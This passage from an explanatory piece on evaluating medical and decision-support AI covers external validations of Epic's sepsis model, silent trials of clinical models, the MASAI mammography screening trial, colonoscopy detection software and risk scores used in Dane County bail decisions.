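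The researchers used an alert cut-off of 6, within Epic's recommended range. The model alerted staff in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. It identified 843 of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Alerting at random on 18% of stays would have found about 18% of the cases, so the model was not much better than chance.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low cut-off, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model to the hospital. The objection to the cut-off is weak because a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The cut-off also does not affect AUROC.

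Epic made a better argument about the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, since these are the patients an early warning is meant to help. However, staff would have had to assess about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

The company also said its customers could see the model's full formula and accuracy figures, according to TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*. This access would help a hospital run its own test of the model, but it does not replace published results.

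### When a warning counts as early

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

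A second Michigan study, the source of the AUROC of 0.62 given earlier for the early version, tested the effect of timing directly, using scores the model had already produced for 77,000 adults in hospital. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results as percentages that correspond to AUROC. The figure was 87% for all predictions from the whole stay, above Epic's own range, but 53% for predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

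The model had not lost its accuracy on the way to Michigan, but its best predictions came too late to be of much use.

The original model's performance also depended on the hospital. In a study of nine hospitals, it did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

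### The revised model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis algorithm in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can train it on their own records. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis, and said that doctors from leading health organisations had helped choose it.

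The largest outside test so far covers 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had trained the model on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported the AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92 mentioned earlier, compared with Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The original version scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients, and the new one was better at every site.

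False alarms remained common. When the researchers set the cut-off at each site to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That cut-off was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's cut-off could catch a very different share of cases.

The 60% sensitivity figure also excludes some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, and they excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those cases as missed, the model's sensitivity there was about 42%.

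Many hospitals were still using the weaker original model three years after its replacement came out. In August 2025, Epic said that more than 100 health care organisations still used the original and 95 were using the new version.

### One model, several scores

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested the new version at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts, without showing its scores to staff. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three definitions to the same 198,494 encounters:

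| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Sepsis-3 | Research; Epic trained the model on it | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | The CDC's monitoring of sepsis | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

A company could truthfully advertise any of the three AUROCs. The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were more often right under Sepsis-3, mainly because more than twice as many patients counted as cases under that definition. The predictive values are for the cut-off that best balanced sensitivity and specificity under each definition.

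The choice of patients without sepsis matters just as much. About 68% of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. Many of the patients who went home were easy to rank, so including them raised the overall score even though the model was no better at judging difficult cases.

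Dutta and colleagues say that performance did not fall significantly when they used only predictions from before clinicians recognised sepsis. This is true for most of their comparisons, but under the Sepsis-3 definition, AUROC fell to 0.75 when they kept only predictions from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis. A measure of how often alerts were right rose at the same time, so the restriction may have left a sicker group of patients, who were harder to rank by risk.

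Researchers also have to decide how to score a model that makes a new prediction every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the revised version, without local training, at three Tufts Medicine hospitals in the Boston area. The study first gave each hospital stay one score, which was the highest prediction in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. Scored this way, the model had an AUROC of 0.86.

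Then, for every hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every correct one, compared with 6 under the first method. The researchers also simulated a common way to reduce alerts, which is to silence them for eight hours after each one. An early false alert could then suppress a later correct one, and the AUROC fell to 0.53.

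The second method is closer to what a nurse experiences, but 0.62 is an imperfect measure of the model's accuracy. Most cases of sepsis began in the first 12 hours, so the figures for later hours are based on few cases. The researchers also averaged separate AUROCs for each hour, which leaves out any accuracy the model gains by giving higher scores soon after patients arrive, when their risk is higher. Wong and colleagues pooled predictions across hours and got 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours.

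### How often accuracy falls

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that researchers had tested on outside data. Performance was lower on the outside data for 70 of them (81%). On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell by at least 0.05 for 42 (49%) and by at least 0.10 for 21 (24%).

A fall in performance is therefore normal, but in about half of the cases it was small or absent. Some decline is likely even if the new hospital is no different from the old one, because developers tend to publish the version that scored best in their own tests, and part of its lead is usually luck.

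Performance can fall sharply at other sites, and local data can sometimes help restore it. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a model for predicting severe bleeding after childbirth whose AUROC was only 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local records raised its AUROC to 0.75.

A review by researchers at Northwell Health in New York combined 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The average AUROC was 0.65 for predicting sepsis, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.79 for patient deterioration, according to TechTarget. The review's search ended in August 2025, before the three 2026 studies of the revised sepsis model appeared, so 0.65 is a poor estimate of how well Epic's current version performs.

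### Authorised devices and recalls

A product can be authorised without being tested at several hospitals, and Windecker and colleagues found prospective studies for only a small share of authorised AI devices. Research on medical AI more broadly has a similar weakness. *Clinical AI Has Boomed* (Handler, 2026) describes a review of more than 500 studies, in which nearly half used medical exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data.

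Recalls are a rough way to check whether missing evidence matters. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) linked 60 of 950 authorised devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices with no reported clinical validation.

This fits the idea that testing catches faults before a product goes on sale, but it is weak evidence. Companies recall devices for many reasons, including software faults that an accuracy study would not detect. Companies that run clinical studies may also be more careful in other ways. And a model that misses a third of cases may never be recalled, because nobody is counting the missed cases.

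### Which results become known

A developer whose product does badly at another hospital has little reason to publish the result, which makes published accuracy look too high. Independent researchers have the opposite incentive, because a failure in a product that hundreds of hospitals use is more newsworthy than a success, and this bias makes published accuracy look too low. It is unclear which bias is stronger.

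Vendors can also decline to be tested. Of the 25 companies invited to the London comparison, 17 did not fully take part, including Google and the maker of IDx-DR. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some may have feared poor results. Others may not have wanted to spend the time, but the eight that took part were probably more confident in their products than the average vendor.

Famous failures are also not a random sample. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the 2021 Michigan result the "canonical" case of a model that fails after deployment, and note that Epic has since revised the model. The revised model's AUROC was close to Epic's figures or higher in all four health systems, though someone who knew only the Michigan result would probably have expected it to fall short.

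### What stored records leave out

The London images came from an established service whose staff followed a national protocol. Running a program on them doesn't show how well a new clinic's staff would photograph eyes, or how often they would have to try again. Some products can prompt staff to retake a photograph while the patient is still in the chair, but a test on stored images leaves out this step.

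A hospital's archive may also include results that staff entered too late for a program to use at the time. This was less of a risk in the sepsis studies because most used scores the model had calculated while patients were in hospital.

Staff decisions also determine which patients the records count as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, as researchers usually compute it, a patient counts only if someone ordered a culture and antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis the staff never recognised would benefit most from a warning, but they count as not having sepsis, so a correct alert for them counts as a false alarm.

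Records from before a hospital introduced a system also cannot show how staff would respond to it. The Michigan researchers counted 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, but they could not tell how many of them doctors would have treated sooner after already answering dozens of false alarms.

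## Silent trials: running a system live without acting on it

A hospital can fill some of these gaps by running the system on current patients and hiding its output from staff. During this silent trial, also called shadow mode, staff treat patients as usual, so the predictions cannot affect the outcomes.

### Setting up a silent trial

The developer locks the model, and engineers connect it to the hospital's live records. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works at Stanford Health Care in California. A doctor's click, such as signing an order for a blood test, can trigger a prediction. The software can also make predictions at fixed intervals for every patient on a ward. Each time, it fetches the patient's data, runs the model and stores the prediction with the time and the inputs. When the outcome appears in the records, another program pairs it with the stored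 prediction.

A silent trial has to run long enough for the outcomes to be known. At Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, researchers tested a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. They ran it on 1,052 admissions over six months and checked the results month by month, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*.

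Before the trial starts, the plan should specify what results would justify showing the output to staff. Besides accuracy, *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists calibration, differences between subgroups, delays, missing data and how often patients fall outside the group the model was built for. Silent trials also work outside hospitals. Amsterdam, for example, tested its welfare system on live applications without consequences for the applicants.

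### A model that flagged every kidney

Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine. In many infants it goes away without treatment, but some have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat ultrasounds every three to six months for several years, and some children also have a test with a radioactive tracer and a catheter. Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery.

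Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, report what happened when the team ran it on new patients between August and December 2020:

| Model | Test data | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Held-out fifth of the old scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| Original | First silent trial (523 kidney scans) | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Age and side of the body added | First silent trial | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
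| Same, with images saved as JPEG files | First silent trial | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Retrained on the old scans and the first trial | Second silent trial (711 kidney scans) | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

The original model flagged every kidney. The team first suspected that the patient population had changed. Children in the silent trial averaged 35 weeks old, down from 61, and 42% of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, up from 36%. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney made almost no difference.

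The main cause was the image format. The old scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and loaded them again, AUROC rose to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side. The confidence interval for the failed test ran from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests the model gave nearly every scan the same score. JPEG compression usually alters an image only slightly, so the software may also have read the two formats differently.

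The cut-off was still a problem after the format was fixed. The team had chosen it on older data to give a sensitivity of 90%, because a missed obstruction is especially harmful. With the corrected images, the model still flagged about three-quarters of the scans in the first trial. In the second trial, about 73 of its 366 flags were correct. Sensitivity was well above 90%, so a higher cut-off would probably have avoided some of the false alarms and still met the 90% target.

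The team also compared subgroups in the second trial by sex, side, ultrasound machine and postal area. Sensitivity was at least 95% wherever they could measure it. But the 75 obstructed scans came from only 28 children, and only 6 of the scans were of girls. Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow. They also write that specificity was above 50% in every group, although their figures show 48% for children with swelling on the left side.

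### Testing a model that has changed

The original model failed the first silent trial, which was an independent test. The team then scored five altered versions on the same scans, so the 0.85 is a development result rather than an independent one. However, luck cannot explain an increase of more than 0.3.

The 0.91 is better evidence because it comes from scans that played no part in the changes. It may still be somewhat too high. About two-thirds of the scans in the second trial were follow-up scans, and children with this condition return every few months, so some of these children could also have been in the training data. Kwong and colleagues do not say whether they excluded them.

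Other teams could plan two rounds from the start. In the first, they would look for faults and change whatever they liked. For the second, they would lock the model and the cut-off and test them on new patients against a target.

### Twelve laboratory models at Stanford

The Toronto failure was extreme. Corbin and colleagues give a better idea of an ordinary decline because they tested 12 models. When a doctor orders a blood test, each model predicts whether one of the results will be abnormal. The aim is to reduce unnecessary testing. The researchers trained and tested the models on orders from 2015 to 2021, then ran them silently from 11 January to 15 February 2023.

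| Result predicted | AUROC on old records | AUROC in the silent trial | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.08 |
| White blood cells | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Potassium | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Haemoglobin | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Blood urea nitrogen | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Magnesium | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Haematocrit | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.03 |
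| Albumin | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.03 |
| Creatinine | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Platelets | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| Calcium | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

All 12 scores fell, by an average of just under 0.05. Chance could explain the smallest drops but probably not the whole pattern. If Stanford had required an AUROC of at least 0.70, ten models would have passed on the old records and eight in the silent trial.

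Corbin and colleagues suggest three causes. Patients and medical practice may have changed. Some information in the research database may not have been available when the models made their predictions. And the live system stores data differently from the research database, and the researchers matched the two imperfectly. They did not measure how much each cause contributed. The models did better when more inputs were available, which fits the second and third explanations, but the patients had also changed. Those who had magnesium tests averaged 62 years old in the silent trial and 53 in the old records.

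The five weeks of cloud computing cost less than $300, although Stanford also needed engineers and data scientists to run the system. The silent period was the best time to measure the models' accuracy. If doctors later rely on the models to skip tests with predictable results, the hospital will no longer learn those results, and the remaining tests will be the hardest to predict.

A smaller decline can be hard to distinguish from chance. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* (Shamout, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent test of an early version of its X-ray model at a New York hospital in May and June 2020. AUROC was 0.717, compared with 0.748 on older records. Only 38 of the 375 X-rays were followed within four days by death, a move to intensive care or the use of a ventilator, so the confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 0.80.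 The model's performance may have declined, stayed the same or improved.

### An AI system that reads clinical notes

Immune checkpoint inhibitors are cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. In up to 40% of patients, the immune system also attacks healthy organs, and doctors often record these side effects only in written notes. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues built a system at Mass General Brigham and Dana-Farber in Boston to find six of these side effects, including inflammation of the lungs and heart muscle (*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, 2026).

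The system uses GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI language model from 2025, and splits the work into stages. It decides whether a note describes a side effect, grades its severity, and then records whether the doctor blamed the drug and how certain the doctor was. It runs the first two stages three times each, and another copy of the model settles any differences between the runs.

The researchers measured accuracy with F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

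F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

On 263 older notes, the system had an F1 of 0.92 for detecting current side effects and 0.91 for past ones. The team then ran it silently on 884 new notes from May to July 2025, and F1 fell to 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The system's severity grades matched the human reviewer's in 62% of the notes.

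Combining detection with the labels for blame and certainty in the live scores cannot explain the drop, because the system had scored at least 0.91 on all three in the older notes. A difference in averaging might explain part of it. Each older score is the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent", but Gallifant and colleagues do not say whether they averaged the live scores the same way. If 0.72 is the score for "present" alone and the score for "absent" was 0.98, the comparable figure would be 0.85.

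The team attributes the decline to newer note templates, different ways of writing and a wider range of patients. It had also refined the system's instructions using only 26 notes, all from patients with lung inflammation. The labels used to judge the system may have contributed too. Two people labelled the first 102 live notes and agreed closely, but one research assistant labelled the other 782 alone, and any mistakes in those labels would usually make the system look worse.

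### What happens when staff see the output

A silent trial cannot show whether doctors would notice a warning, believe it or do anything useful about it. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly argues that silent testing may suggest that a program would reduce pathologists' workload but cannot establish that it does.

Gallifant and colleagues therefore ran a separate experiment in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the system's suggestions, in random order. The median time per note was 4.0 minutes with the suggestions and 7.1 without them. Staff graded all six current side effects correctly in 26% of notes with the suggestions and 19% without them. They also agreed with each other much more often when they had the suggestions. This could be because the suggestions were good, or because everyone copied the same ones, including those that were wrong.

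The notes in this experiment came from the older set, on which the system had scored 0.92. Staff might have gained less, or copied more mistakes, if they had used the live notes.

### Few trials and few pass marks

Kwong, Corbin, Gallifant and their colleagues report no score below which they would have abandoned their systems. Without such a cutoff, a silent trial can easily become a period of repairs, with developers changing a system after terrible results but accepting mediocre ones. Corbin and colleagues do recommend that hospitals use results from silent trials, rather than from old records, to decide whether to go ahead.

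The published evidence is also thin. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases for studies of how medical AI was evaluated after development. They included only 18, sorted into five groups, one of which was silent trials. They call this stage of testing "conceptually unsettled". Published trials are a poor guide to how often silent testing stops a system, because failures often go unpublished. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduced CANAIRI, an international collaboration that makes the case for testing AI locally.

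### Withholding a correct warning

The stored output may include a correct warning about a patient whose doctors have missed the problem. The patient may come to harm if the researchers say nothing, but telling the doctors means the trial is no longer silent.

One defence of not acting on the warnings is that nobody yet knows which are correct. Doctors shown the kidney model's first live results would have seen a prediction that every child needed surgery. Even in the second trial, about four in five warnings were wrong. This defence weakens as evidence builds up, so a trial should end once it has enough cases to show how reliable the warnings are.

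Researchers who let the software store its warnings and don't look at them until later are choosing to avoid the information, even if they may seem to be withholding nothing. *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings* argues that if researchers should sometimes disclose medical findings they come across by accident, they should sometimes look for them too. It concedes that genomics researchers may not have this duty yet because of the costs and uncertain benefits, and the same could be true of researchers running an untested model.

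Researchers who look for hidden signs of consciousness in unresponsive patients face a similar choice. *Ethical Considerations in Clinical Trials for Disorders of Consciousness* finds a strong case for telling families and doctors about such results, even inconclusive ones. But disclosure could distort the study or give families false hope or false despair.

The harm of withholding warnings during a silent trial depends largely on how quickly they lose their value. Doctors follow children with hydronephrosis for years, so a hospital could run the model again at the next scan, once it has been tested. A sepsis warning may be useless by the next day. For urgent conditions, the trial plan could let a clinician outside the study review the most extreme predictions and contact the ward, and researchers could then analyse those patients separately.

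Such an exception would also affect consent. The ethics board for the New York X-ray study waived consent because the research posed no more than minimal risk. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when researchers use their data in an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. Unlike a fully silent trial, one that passes on urgent warnings does affect those decisions.

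## Randomised trials: whether an accurate tool improves decisions and outcomes

A randomised trial can show whether a system's output helps anyone, which a silent trial cannot. Staff handle a randomly chosen group of cases with the system and the rest without it, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. If their results differ by more than chance would explain, the cause is the system and how staff used it.

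### From a correct answer to a better outcome

Suppose 100 hospital patients have a dangerous infection, and a warning system flags 90 of them. Doctors have already recognised the infection in 60 of the 90 and started treatment. Of the other 30, staff see the warning in time for 24 and believe it for 12 of those. Earlier treatment saves a quarter of the 12, or 3 patients. Raising the system's sensitivity from 90% to 95%, with everything else staying in proportion, would save about 0.2 more, while 3 more would be saved if staff believed every warning they saw in time.

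A very accurate tool can therefore be useless if it mostly repeats what staff already know, or if no effective treatment follows. It can also do harm, such as when staff rely on it and stop looking carefully themselves. Net benefit, the measure used earlier to compare cut-offs, doesn't reflect these problems because it counts every correct flag as a gain, whether or not anyone acts on it.

### The MASAI trial

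European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram (breast X-ray), but many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI software could reduce the number of radiologists needed to read most mammograms from two to one.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, a random number generator assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading after staff had taken their mammograms. In the AI group, the program Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the program marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images. Radiologists always decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

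The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is a better measure than the number of cancers found at screening, because a program could raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm.

The plan also included an early safety check, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. The researchers could stop the trial if AI-supported reading found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. This limit was lenient, but the detection rate with AI after 80,000 women was well above it, at 6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1 without AI.

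### How the margin decides the verdict

In MASAI, AI-supported reading could pass without being better than standard reading, as long as it was not worse by more than the non-inferiority margin, the loss that researchers agree in advance to tolerate. Lång and colleagues set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, so the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the interval-cancer rate with AI to the rate with standard reading had to be below 1.20.

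In the final results, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The same data would have led to different verdicts under different margins:

| Margin | Highest tolerable rate per 1,000, given 1.76 in the standard group | Verdict |
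|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.94 | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 15% | 2.02 | Not shown to be non-inferior |
| 20% (used in MASAI) | 2.11 | Non-inferior |
| 25% | 2.20 | Non-inferior |

The published rates imply 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the standard group. A standard calculation on these counts reproduces the published confidence interval. By the same calculation, the trial would have failed with 84 interval cancers in the AI group. It would also have failed if both groups had had 93, because the upper limit would have been about 1.33. The trial therefore passed narrowly, but the result doesn't suggest that AI-supported reading is worse, since most of the interval is below 1.

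A stricter margin would have required a far larger trial. If the two methods are equally good and 1.76 women per 1,000 have an interval cancer, a trial needs roughly 270,000 women per group for an 80% chance of passing with a 20% margin, and 980,000 with a 10% margin. MASAI had about 53,000 per group, so it probably passed either because AI-supported reading was somewhat better or because of luck.

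Lång and colleagues say only that they chose the 20% margin by considering both the reading workload and the number of interval cancers. In a group the size of MASAI's, 20% more interval cancers would be about 19 women, and the AI group needed 48,444 fewer readings. The margin therefore allowed up to one extra interval cancer for every 2,600 readings saved, or about 50 hours of a radiologist's time at the researchers' assumed speed. Some women might consider that a poor trade-off, but the increase did not occur in the trial.

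### What MASAI found

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and called back only 7 more women who turned out not to have cancer. Much of this came from concentrating attention on high-risk examinations. Among the first 80,000 women, the program marked 1.2% of examinations in the AI group as extra high risk, and these contained 56% of the cancers that screening found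 in that group.

The 12% difference in interval cancers could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.41), but news coverage often presented it as an established reduction. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) calls it a "clinically relevant improvement". The increase in cancers found at screening is much more certain.

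### Overdiagnosis and other objections

The main medical worry is overdiagnosis, which means finding and treating cancers that would never have caused harm. Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, but over the whole period doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Chance alone would not easily explain this gap. The 65 extra cancers may include both harmless ones and dangerous ones that doctors would otherwise have found years later.

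Each overdiagnosed cancer also raises sensitivity, which here is the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found. If all 65 extra cancers were harmless, excluding them would lower sensitivity to 77%, which is still above 73.8% but by only half the original margin.

When the first results came out in 2023, one expert told the Science Media Centre that data on the tumours' grade and biological type would help to settle the question. Hernström and colleagues later reported that radiologists found 68 in situ cancers (abnormal cells that have not yet invaded nearby tissue) with AI and 45 without it. In situ cancers are the most likely to be overdiagnosed, but about half of the increase was in the highest grade and none was in the lowest. The other 53 extra cancers were invasive, and most were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

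*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes the small, invasive tumours as a sign of genuine benefit. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a harmless tumour would also usually be small and confined to the breast. The data on grade are more reassuring. ScienceBlog's *AI Catches More Breast Cancers and Cuts Radiologist Workload by Nearly Half* points out that finding more in situ cancers at screening did not lead to fewer in situ cancers between screenings, although there were only about 11 of these interval cancers in the whole trial. Later screening rounds will be more informative, because fewer dangerous cancers should turn up in them if AI found such cancers early.

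The trial was also limited to one country, one make of X-ray machine and one reading centre. Of the 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years of experience in breast imaging, and a less experienced one reading alone might miss more cancers or call back more healthy women. Lång and colleagues acknowledge this. The European panel cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18%, so the increase is probably not limited to one Swedish hospital. But neither figure concerns interval cancers. ScienceBlog reports that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

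### Colonoscopy in trials and in everyday practice

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps doctors is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software highlights suspicious areas on the live video. The usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

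*AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. In trials where patients had two examinations in a row, it cut the share of adenomas that doctors missed from 35% to 16%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found relative gains of 15% to 26% for three leading products.

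Results from ordinary practice are mixed:

| Study | Setting | Detection rate without software | Detection rate with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* | Randomised trial, 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada | 37.7% | 38.4% |
| *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* | Randomised trial, 914 patients at five outpatient centres | 32.9% | 34.5% |
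| *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* | Before and after introduction at one rural centre | 30.1% | 35.8% |

Neither of the two randomised trials was large. Together they suggest a gain of about 1 percentage point, give or take 5, so a small benefit is quite possible, but the 8-point gain found in the pooled trials is unlikely in these settings.

Experience might explain the difference. The doctors in both trials were experienced, so they may have missed little that the software could find. Those at the outpatient centres had all been practising for more than ten years. At the rural centre, a family doctor and two general surgeons did the examinations, none of them a specialist in the digestive system. But experience cannot be the whole explanation, because *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and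 Less-Experienced Endoscopists* notes that several earlier reviews had found benefits among experienced doctors too.

The products and patients also differed. The outpatient centres used EndoMind, which is not one of the three leading products. At the seven hospitals, four in five patients came because of symptoms or for follow-up rather than for routine screening. Doctors know when the software is on, and in some trials this may have made them look more carefully.

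The rural study has that last problem too, and its design is weaker because anything else that changed at the centre could have raised the detection rate. One surgeon's rate rose by 9 points and the other's by only 2.

Even the pooled trials did not measure the outcome patients care about. Finding more adenomas should prevent some cancers, but many adenomas never become cancer, so a detection rate does not measure how many patients the extra findings helped.

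### Risk scores for judges in Dane County

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a court official decides soon after an arrest whether the person can go free on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or must first deposit money (cash bail). The Public Safety Assessment is a points formula that uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. These formulas are much simpler than the image-reading programs above, but they raise the same question of whether a prediction improves a decision.

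In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), clerks calculated the scores in every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. The judge was free to ignore the scores, and also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest in every case.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 early cases. Judges who saw the recommendation agreed with it 75.5% of the time, compared with 69.9% when they had not seen it:

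| Recommendation | Judge imposed cash bail without seeing it | Judge imposed cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The two changes almost cancelled out, so judges imposed cash bail in about 25% of cases in both groups.

It is harder to tell whether the decisions became more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error: releasing someone on a signature bond who then commits a crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed a crime on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

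Randomisation offers a way around this. About the same share of each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. If judges with the score correctly release more of these people, they must be demanding cash unnecessarily from fewer of them, by the same amount. In symbols, where TN is the share of all cases in which the judge correctly chose a signature bond and FP is the share with unnecessary cash bail:

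FP with score − FP without score = TN without score − TN with score

In Imai and colleagues' published counts, the share of people who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4% without scores and 53.1% with them, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share who got a signature bond and did commit a new crime fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Total errors therefore fell by roughly 1.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant improvement, whether they looked at new crimes, violent crimes or missed court dates.

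Following the formula's recommendations automatically would probably have been worse. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, and following it would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The researchers also gave the formula's information to Llama 3, an older language model, and its recommendations were harsher than the judge's decisions too.

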